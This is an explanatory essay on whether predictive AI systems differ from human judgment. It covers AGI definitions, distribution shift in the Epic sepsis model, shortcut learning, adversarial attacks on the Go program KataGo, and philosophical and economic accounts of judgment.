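# Narrow Predictive AI and General Judgment: Is There a Gap, and Will It Close?

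## What narrow prediction and general judgment mean

Most artificial intelligence in use today works by prediction, which means filling in unknown information from known information. The unknown part may be a diagnosis, the next word of a sentence or the next movement of a robot arm. In bounded fields, such systems often match or beat human specialists. But people also have to act when a situation is new, when nobody has spelled out the goal, or when they cannot be sure they know enough. Doing this well is usually called judgment. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether predictive systems have judgment, have some of it, or could ever acquire it.

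Public debate tends to focus instead on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

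Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* requires the level of most human experts, but only for intellectual work at a computer, and on that definition rates Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI. The same model would do much worse under a definition that included physical work such as plumbing. Whether a system counts as AGI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the system does,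 which abilities are being judged and which people it is compared with.

### How a predictor learns

Take a medical risk score. Engineers begin with the records of past patients. Each record has an input x (age, blood values, perhaps an image) and a known answer y (whether the patient turned out to have the disease). The model is a formula f with many adjustable numbers in it, its weights, written together as θ. A loss function L turns the distance between the model's output and the right answer into a single number, and training is a search for the weights that make this number smallest on average. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is:

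best θ = arg min E[ L( f(x; θ), y ) ]

E stands for the average over the source of the examples. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a patient had the disease, the loss is about 0.1 when the model put the chance of disease at 0.9, and about 2.3 when it put the chance at 0.1. The back-propagation algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and a separate program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers repeat this over the whole collection of examples, usually many times.

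Before training starts, they also set some records aside. A model that had merely memorized its examples would do badly on these held-out cases, so a good score is evidence of generalization, meaning good performance on cases outside the training data. But the held-out records normally come from the same hospitals, cameras and years as the rest. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network, reported in 2018, that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to answer "malignant" when the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. Test photographs from the same collection would show the same pattern, so the shortcut would raise the test score. This sort of held-out test does not protect against distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop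 a system and the data it receives in use.

### Narrow and predictive are different properties

A language model learns by nearly the same recipe, with text in place of patient records. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the objective. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words (strictly, of word pieces known as tokens), each one conditional on everything before it:

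P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) · P(x2 | x1) · … · P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

The right answer at each step is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. After the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", training raises the probability of "deserved" or "expected" and lowers that of "grapes". The biggest difference from the risk score is the range of material: enormous quantities of web pages, books, computer code and video transcripts.

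Human workers then pick the best of several answers, and developers use these choices to train the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for good results, and training adjusts its weights to earn more reward over a whole sequence of steps. This doesn't require a correct example to copy. A current chatbot thus starts as a text predictor, but then gets a good deal of training that aims at something other than predicting text.

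"Narrow" and "predictive" are separate properties. A narrow system is one that people train and use for a single bounded task or domain. The risk score is both narrow and predictive, while a pocket calculator is narrow but does not predict anything. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, uses the calculator as its example of superhuman skill without general intelligence. A language model is trained to predict but is hardly narrow in the ordinary sense. The failures of single-task predictors therefore do not automatically carry over to language models, and the claim that "it only predicts the next word" does not prove that a model is narrow.

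Breadth is also separate from skill, and it comes in degrees. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme rates performance and generality separately, so a system can be both superhuman and narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as binary, either narrow or general. They propose five levels, the highest covering every human cognitive task.

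*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) rejects the usual classification. It measures a system's narrowness by how much people must intervene to make it work in each new setting. By that measure, even foundation models, the large models that can be used for many tasks, are mostly narrow, because humans do the adapting. The measure captures a real difference, but new employees also need a lot of help in their first weeks. The amount of help would distinguish people from machines only if it fell with experience for people and stayed the same for machines, so it measures learning more than breadth.

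### Five abilities that make up judgment

A prediction alone doesn't determine what to do. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a person running late, whose ability to predict explains how she knows she will be late but not why she should speed up. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) follows the economist Ajay Agrawal and colleagues in saying that a decision also needs a set of possible actions and a judgment about payoffs. In everyday use, judgment is broader than assessing payoffs. It means deciding well when nobody has specified in advance the goal, the relevant facts, or the limits of one's own knowledge.

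That is too loose to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides human cognition into ten faculties with many smaller abilities under them. Five abilities, mostly from that list, cover most of what people mean by judgment.

- Setting or weighing goals. This includes choosing between goals that conflict. A tester can give a system an instruction with two aims that pull against each other, say to finish today and not to disturb the client, and check whether the person who gave the instruction would accept the result.
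- Coping with novelty, which psychologists study as fluid reasoning: finding the pattern in an unfamiliar problem and applying it. The test items have to stay private, because a system that met them or their solutions during training may only be recalling them.
- Knowing when one does not know. Part of this is calibration. Of all the answers to which a system attaches 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be right. The other part is conduct, that is, whether the system then stops, checks or asks. *Defining AI Agents* lists knowing when to seek clarification from a human among the prerequisites of generality.
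- Combining knowledge across domains. Whether an elderly patient should have an operation may depend on surgery, on money and on who can look after him at home. Separate tests of medical and financial knowledge would not show whether a system notices that all three matter.
- Learning on the job. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, once in use, learn "essentially nothing". That leaves out in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, but such gains normally disappear with the input. A fair test would compare the fiftieth task of a kind with the first, and would also check that older skills had survived.

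*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) starts from the failures of current models and arrives at a similar list: monitoring one's own thinking, flexibility, common sense, and updating one's knowledge. It connects these gaps with jaggedness, the pattern in which a system does very well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar or easier. The paper acknowledges that this connection is so far presumed.

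Any such division describes what a system accomplishes but not how, so a philosopher who thinks judgment depends on how the system does it will not accept five good scores as proof. The existing tests are also uneven. Burnell and colleagues find useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Evidence is therefore likely to be thinnest on knowing one's limits and learning on the job, which are the subject of much of the dispute.

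### Which humans, under which conditions

People vary a great deal in all five abilities, and they can fail at them. *Man and machine* (2026) compares judges with risk-assessment tools in criminal courts. A tool predicts from recorded facts such as age, charges and prior record. A judge has those facts and can also notice what the record leaves out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But the judge's fatigue and the defendant's demeanor may also sway the decision. The judge therefore has more information but is subject to more noise, and this comparison alone doesn't establish which has the larger effect.

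Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that humans are general at all. They note that ordinary computers easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, and argue that people feel general because they cannot see their blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that people have finite time and memory, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. Both points can be true, and neither side doubts that people quickly learn a wide range of useful skills, which is what matters for a comparison with machines.

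A comparison needs a stated standard. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the AI system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are given the same instructions and tools. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score. A system could beat the sample's median on every faculty and still fall well short of the specialists an employer would otherwise hire. It could also score in the 99th percentile on eight faculties and below the median on two, and an average would hide the weaknesses that cause trouble in use.

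### Three views and four points of dispute

Some hold that judgment differs in kind from prediction. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a system with judgment must care about the world itself and defer to it. He adds that more data, faster processors and better algorithms will not produce this.

Other researchers think current systems lack specific components that engineers could in principle add. Dupoux and colleagues think the main missing component is autonomous learning, in which a system switches by itself between observing and acting and keeps learning while in use.

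The remaining view is that narrow prediction and general judgment differ in breadth and training, so a system that learns to predict broadly enough, and is then trained further, becomes generally competent. Chen and colleagues hold that current language models already have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another.

Much of the argument between these camps is about four questions, one of which is whether a machine can learn payoffs. A model learns something about what people want from human workers' choices between answers. But Zhu, who writes about agents for many different tasks, assumes for simplicity that the reward is already given and notes that designing one is a separate engineering problem.

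Researchers also disagree about whether prediction yields a world model, an internal model of how an environment works that predicts the effects of actions. The Yale Review contrasts the views of two prominent researchers. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network learning to predict text is learning a model of the world. Yann LeCun, writing with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022, said that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence. Zhu takes a middle position, that a predictor may well pick up such a model because text is full of actions and their consequences, but that plausible continuations do not guarantee correct predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over many steps.

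The camps also differ on how well skills transfer to new cases. Sutskever himself has since said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", so someone can believe in learned world models without believing that skills transfer as they do in humans.

The last question is whether physical competence follows from the other abilities. Chen and his coauthors exclude physical ability. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports their example of Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that their definition covers almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet they leave out motor control. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also raises the factual question of whether a system that does well with text would cope in an ordinary house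 if it had a robot body. Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak once proposed testing a machine by sending it into a random kitchen to see whether it can make a cup of coffee.

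## How accurate predictors fail outside their domain

Engineers can use a held-out test to estimate how often a model will be right on new cases from the same source. Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 held-out photographs correctly. If those photographs are a random sample, its accuracy on the whole source is almost certainly between 89 and 91 percent, regardless of how the classifier works. But this calculation assumes that the cases in training, testing and use are all independent draws from one probability distribution P(x, y), where x is the input and y is the right answer.

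When another clinic starts using the model, P may change, which is called distribution shift. The clinic may have a different camera, which changes the inputs, P(x). The disease may be rarer there, which changes P(y). Or patients with the same blood values may now recover because of a new treatment, which changes the relation between input and answer, P(y | x). Training made the average loss small under the old distribution, which guarantees a small loss at the clinic only if the two distributions are close.

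### When the disease becomes rarer

Even a model that works exactly as well as before can become much less useful. Take a test with a sensitivity of 80 percent, which means that it raises an alarm for 80 of every 100 ill patients, and a specificity of 90 percent, which means that it stays silent for 90 of every 100 healthy ones. If p is the share of patients who are ill, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are right = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

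| Per 1,000 patients | 20% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |

The chance of an alarm is unchanged for each ill patient and each healthy patient, but there are many more healthy patients who can set one off.

Something like this happens in real hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model's second version at four US health systems. The study used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the model ranks patients by risk. AUROC is the probability that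 a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

The model scored 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But when the alarm threshold at each site was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 20 percent of alarms were correct in Cleveland, compared with 26 percent in Oregon. Cleveland's figure was lower because only 1.8 percent of its patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4 percent in Oregon. If sepsis had been as common in Cleveland as in Oregon, about half of Cleveland's alarms would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

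AUROC depends on which patients without the disease are in the comparison, though not on how common the disease is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for the same version over all visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. About two thirds of those visits were by emergency patients who then went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Someone with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below someone with sepsis, so including many such patients raises the AUROC.

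A change in how common the disease is may be the easiest shift to deal with. A hospital can count its cases and adjust the alarm threshold, although raising it also means missing more patients. A change in how the model's cues relate to the disease is much harder to deal with.

### Cues that stop working

Training reinforces whatever features of the data lower the loss. If a network has seen cows mostly on grass, the green background lowers the loss almost as well as the animal's shape does, and it is easier to detect. Once the network relies on the background, it makes few errors, so it has little left to learn the shape from. It will therefore do well on held-out photographs of cows on grass but fail on a picture of a cow on a beach.

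This is shortcut learning, or relying on a cue that happens to correlate with the answer, as the skin-lesion network did with rulers. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarizes earlier findings that image networks may use background or texture instead of the features that define an object.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of shortcut learning. They note related issues in animal psychology and education, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, biological and artificial. A pupil who memorizes the answers to past exams, for example, is also relying on a shortcut. Shortcuts alone therefore don't distinguish machines from people. It would be more informative to compare how quickly each can detect that a shortcut has stopped working, and how each responds.

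Sometimes the training data do not favor the wrong cue, but they don't favor the right one either. This is underspecification, the subject of D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A small made-up example shows how it works. Suppose that in the training hospital a blood marker a and a nurse's rating b always have the same value, and that the marker alone gives the true risk. Engineers fit a model of the form

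risk = w·a + (1 − w)·b

Because a and b are equal, the output is the same for every value of w, and so is the loss on both the training and held-out records. The final value of w depends on accidents, such as the random numbers from which training started. Suppose the engineers then move the model to a hospital where nurses don't record the rating, so that b is always 0 and the formula gives w·a. The output is nine tenths of the true risk if w is 0.9, but only a tenth if w is 0.1.

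More records from the first hospital would never reveal the difference, which appears only in cases where the marker and the rating disagree. This model has one adjustable number, but a large network has billions, so many different settings of those numbers could fit its training data equally well.

### The Epic sepsis model since 2018

The first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model is an older but well-documented case. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

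Andrew Wong, who also led the 2026 study, and his colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on their own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with who developed sepsis, which happened in 7 percent of stays. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alarm threshold of 6, the model raised alarms in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified just 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, the group a warning could have helped most.

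Part of the gap comes from how sepsis is defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. When Dutta and colleagues scored one model on one set of patients under three standard definitions of sepsis, its AUROCs were 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85.

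Differences between hospitals within a single study are harder to explain in this way. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the model's first version, with more than 900,000 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. One of the three studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Good warnings would presumably be most valuable at those hospitals.

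A later University of Michigan analysis of 77,000 adult patients found signs that the sepsis model relied on a shortcut. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 percent of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62 percent when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

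Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. The researchers suspect that its predictions partly reflected suspicions already present in the doctors' records. If so, much of its apparent predictive ability came from the doctors it was supposed to warn.

Some predictors lose less accuracy than this in new settings. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's tools and found that the company's patient deterioration index had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 at outside hospitals, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. A tool for predicting death within a certain period had an AUROC of 0.76, well below Epic's figure of 0.89.

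Epic calls this one the End-of-Life Care Index. Outside Epic's products, *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.81 in external validation for the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Performance often drops at a new site, but nobody can know by how much without measuring it there.

In 2022 Epic released the second version, which uses a different type of model and which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past records. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters. Depending on the site, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only predictions made before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to depend much less on the doctors' suspicions. The results from Boston are more mixed. Leaving out predictions made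 after the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture made no difference under the definition used to train the model, but leaving out those made after the first order for lactate, another blood test, cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

The new version still has limits. At the threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 percent of its alarms were false, and the threshold score ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. The study also left out between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The most important limit is that all four sites had fine-tuned the model before using it, so the results can't show how well it would work at a hospital whose records it wasn't trained on. Engineers dealt with the shift largely by training the model on data closer to where it would be used. That is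 a sensible fix, but it depends on engineers noticing that one is needed. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organizations still had the old one.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, the rules, the board and the goal stay the same between training and use, and only the opponent is new. Players take turns placing stones, and a player loses a group of stones if the opponent completely surrounds it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses these estimates to look ahead.

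Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network, but had no access to the weights. With less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97 percent of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

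The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo mainly by getting it to build a group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounding the loop while KataGo fails to react. Human experts have learned this method and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large loops. If such loops seldom come up in self-play, the rule's errors on them add little to the training loss, so training does little to correct it.

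An opponent that searches for weak spots is a much harsher test than an ordinary new opponent. The 97 percent therefore measures how badly KataGo does in the worst case, not how often it would lose to people who play normally, against whom it remains extremely strong.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs, one of which KataGo's developer had already tried. From December 2022, he started a small share of the self-play games from looped positions, and the resulting networks held off the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries. One used a larger loop and won 56 percent of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

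Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91 percent of games, though at a much lower search depth. It set up positions in which KataGo gave up two stones for nothing, because the rule against repeating an earlier board position stopped it from recapturing. A commenter under *Beyond the Board* explains that the exact form of this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions, and that the network shows no sign of taking it into account. This is another example of underspecification, because a network that takes the rule into account and one that doesn't would get almost the same results in self-play.

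For the next repair, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42 percent of games against it when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. That attacker used about a quarter of the defender's computing. The researchers also replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, the type most language models use, to test whether the old design caused the weakness. The transformer lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker trained against it.

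The repairs did make attacks take more compute, and defending against any one fixed attack was easy. But the networks didn't learn the general idea. To a person, the new loops look like small variations on the old one, and it is easy to explain to a beginner how to defend against them. These results cover networks up to May 2024, and a larger network or a different training method might do better. Still, they are good evidence that a network can be superhuman on average and yet fail to generalize where an amateur would succeed.

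### One learning method, many separate systems

KataGo's training follows the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in 2018. In all three games, AlphaZero received the rules, played against itself and adjusted its network to predict good moves and the winner. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. A general learning method can therefore produce narrow systems, and the weaknesses of one trained network are only limited evidence about what the same method could learn from other data.

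Some people go further and argue that no general learning method can exist at all. They often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in a more general form than the one given here. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states it as follows. Let X be a finite set of possible inputs and Y a finite set of labels. A problem is a function that assigns a label to every input, and P is the uniform distribution over all such functions, so that each is equally probable. A learning algorithm A sees the correct labels for a training set Xm. Then for every algorithm and every training set, the expected share of errors on the inputs outside the training set is

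L(A, P, Xm) = (|Y| − 1) / |Y|

where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels, such as "ill" and "healthy", the expected error is one half, so the best algorithm in the world does no better than guessing.

The proof starts with a patient who is not in the training set. For every function that fits the training data and labels this patient ill, exactly one other function differs only in labeling the patient healthy. Both functions fit the training data and are equally probable, so the algorithm has no basis for favoring one over the other.

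The theorem is correct, but it depends on all functions being equally probable, and almost all of them are noise. Listing the outputs of a two-label function on n inputs takes n bits, one for each input. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) computer programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one function in 2^k can be described by a program more than k bits shorter than that list. Fewer than one in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a function of nearly maximal complexity has no pattern that a human or machine could learn.

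*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about come from a small, highly structured minority of all conceivable problems. For example, patients with similar symptoms often have similar illnesses. An algorithm that prefers simple rules among those that fit the data can therefore do well in many fields, and the paper argues that neural networks have roughly this preference. The theorem rules out a learner that does well on every conceivable problem, which people can't do either. It leaves open whether one learner could do well on most of the problems that actually come up.

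A network biased toward simple rules can still learn shortcuts. If every cow in its training images stands in a field, "green background" may well be a simpler rule than anything about the shape of a cow. The bias helps only if the training data are varied enough to exclude the simple rules that are wrong.

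## The view that judgment differs in kind from prediction

People who say that AI lacks judgment may be making either of two arguments. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith held that judgment requires a commitment to the world that no calculating machine has. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make the more modest point that knowing what is likely to happen is different from knowing how good or bad it would be. If a machine worked out perfectly how good or bad each outcome would be, it would refute the economists' argument but not Smith's.

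### Relevance and skill

Before Smith, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar argument against the AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s, which followed rules that programmers had written. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that such programs cannot tell which facts are relevant. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age and past results, but in a particular race, a quarrel between the jockey and the owner may matter more. A programmer can add a rule about quarrels, but then needs another rule for when that rule applies, and so on without end.

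Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and years of practice, so they already see a situation as calling for a certain response. He called this skillful coping. An experienced driver, for example, slows down on a wet bend without consulting any rules.

Neural networks weaken Dreyfus's argument because they learn from examples which features matter. He accepted this in a later edition, but he expected a network to generalize as people do only if it shared their needs and had a similar body. The network that took rulers as a sign of skin cancer is consistent with that expectation, but unrepresentative photographs would explain its mistake equally well and more simply.

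### Reckoning and judgment

In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith calls what computers do "reckoning". By this he means manipulating representations, such as symbols or the numbers in a neural network, without understanding what they represent. The term covers both older rule-following programs and machine learning. He defines judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes this definition in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute from the year after his death, and explains that "dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, not indifferent.

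Smith's argument begins with what he calls registering the world, or dividing it into objects, properties and relations. In his Scientific American essay, he says that the world doesn't come already divided, and that how people divide it depends partly on their interests, culture and projects. For example, whether a rock sticking out of the sea counts as an island depends on how much detail one includes. Smith thinks the old programs failed because they started from a ready-made list of objects. He thinks neural networks do better because they retain masses of detail and in some cases, such as games, learn their own way of dividing it up.

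But a system can do this and still not distinguish an object from a description of it. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes Smith's example of a computer that has to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, but Smith is more concerned that it has no means of understanding that the stick is the wrong one. It deals with whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive".

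A system with judgment must also treat the world as the authority when its model of the world conflicts with it. If a cup of coffee seemed to leap two inches into the air, Smith says, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that there was an earthquake, and he would try to correct the mistake. Sometimes the mistake may be in the categories he is using. Smith thinks no finite model of the world can contain everything relevant, so people must always be ready to replace the one they have. This is why parents leave their children with adults. A child left in charge who let a catastrophe happen might protest that she had done everything she was told, but instructions can't cover everything important.

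His last premise is that a system can do all this only if it cares. Something must be at stake for it, and the difference between right and wrong must matter to it. The representations in today's computers matter to the people who use them, but not to the computers. Smith concludes that neither deep learning nor any proposed successor will lead to genuine intelligence.

The premise about caring is the most doubtful, since plenty of programs detect and correct errors without caring. The best reason to accept the premise is that nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. A babysitter who cares about a child will notice an open window even if nobody mentioned windows, while a system working through a checklist will miss it unless windows are on the list. But this shows only that judgment needs an open-ended habit of watching for trouble. Training on a wide enough variety of problems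 might produce the same habit without caring, and we can find out whether it does only by experiment.

### What would count against Smith

Smith wanted his distinction to explain why AI systems are so powerful in some ways and so weak in others, so it should suggest which failures to expect. An experimenter could ask an AI agent to update a client's file, then replace the file halfway through with another of the same name. If Smith is right, the agent will tend to carry on as long as the new file fits the description. The experimenter could also give the agent a stock report showing minus 40 boxes in a warehouse, or leave out of its instructions something that any adult would take for granted.

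A few failures would prove little, because people overlook swapped files too. If Smith is right, systems should keep failing in new kinds of situations however much they are trained on old ones, and careful adults should do much better there. If a system with nothing at stake did about as well as those adults in situations unlike its training, that would be evidence against him. A single good habit wouldn't be enough, since developers can train a system to ask for help without making it care about the result.

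Smith's view could explain KataGo's losses to amateurs by its lack of caring, but a shortage of looped groups in its training would explain them just as well. Tests on a broadly trained system would be more informative, because a lack of relevant examples would be a less likely explanation for its failures.

Smith's defenders could reply that good results would not be enough, since a machine might do everything right and still not care. Performance could then never refute the theory, but the theory could no longer be used to predict performance either. A hospital could not use it to find out whether a doctor or a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes. Apart from any difference in ability, the hospital might still want a doctor to make the decision, because a doctor can take responsibility for it and answer to the family.

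Even sympathetic commentators find the theory unclear. Keer can't always tell which parts describe a specific mechanism and which are placeholders for a future theory. David Chapman, who commented on her review without having read the book, thinks that caring about the world is necessary and that AI lacks it, but he supposes that nobody clearly understands what such caring would mean. Without that understanding, researchers can't try to build a system that cares about the world or test whether one does.

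Smith also calls judgment a standard to which human thinking should aspire, and people often fall short of it. An institution choosing between a person and a machine should compare the machine with the people it actually employs, including when they are tired.

Advances in AI since 2019 have not changed Mitchell's mind. She accepts that AI has won gold medals in mathematics competitions and can converse fluently, but she counts both as reckoning. In her view, it "remains true today" that no approach to AI has even begun to deal with judgment. One of her reasons is that language models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into categories. That is true, but children also take most of their categories from other people, so it matters more whether a learner can revise them later. She also thinks chatbots have no self for which anything could be at stake, though she presents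 this only as her view.

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, writes in his endorsement of Smith's *Computational Reflections* that generative AI produces coherent text without representing lived meaning. He thinks this makes it less suitable for roles that need understanding, care and responsibility.

### Judgment as working out payoffs

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat judgment as something much more ordinary, which is knowing how much you value each outcome. In *Prediction Machines*, they point out that a forecast of rain is of no use to people who don't know how much they like staying dry or hate carrying an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 percent and carrying an umbrella causes 2 units of annoyance. If getting wet would cause 10 units, the expected annoyance of leaving the umbrella at home is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it is better to carry it. If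 getting wet would cause only 5, the expected annoyance is 1.5, and it is better to leave it. The best decision depends on how much you dislike getting wet, even when the forecast is the same.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) builds a model on this idea, in which people have to spend time working out their payoffs. Most models of decisions assume that people already know them. For example, a bank that sees a suspicious credit card payment needs to know the probability of fraud, but also how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and by letting a thief through.

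The decision maker chooses between two actions in a world with two possible states. The safe action always pays S. The risky action pays either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. In each state, the risky action has a chance v of paying R, and the decision maker can find out which payoff applies only by thinking about that state.

In a made-up medical version, a patient has illness A or illness B, with equal probability. The usual treatment is worth 6 for either illness. For either illness, a harsher drug is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, depending on how its benefits compare with its side effects for this patient. On average the drug is worth 5, so a doctor who knows nothing more will choose the usual treatment.

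A perfect diagnosis doesn't help on its own. If the doctor learns that the patient has illness A, the drug is still worth 5 on average, so she chooses the usual treatment. Now suppose she has no diagnosis but can instantly work out what the drug is worth for each illness. One time in four it is worth 10 for both, so she can safely use it, and the expected value rises to ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 = 7. With both the diagnosis and the payoffs, she can use the drug whenever it is worth 10 for the illness the patient actually has, and the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8.

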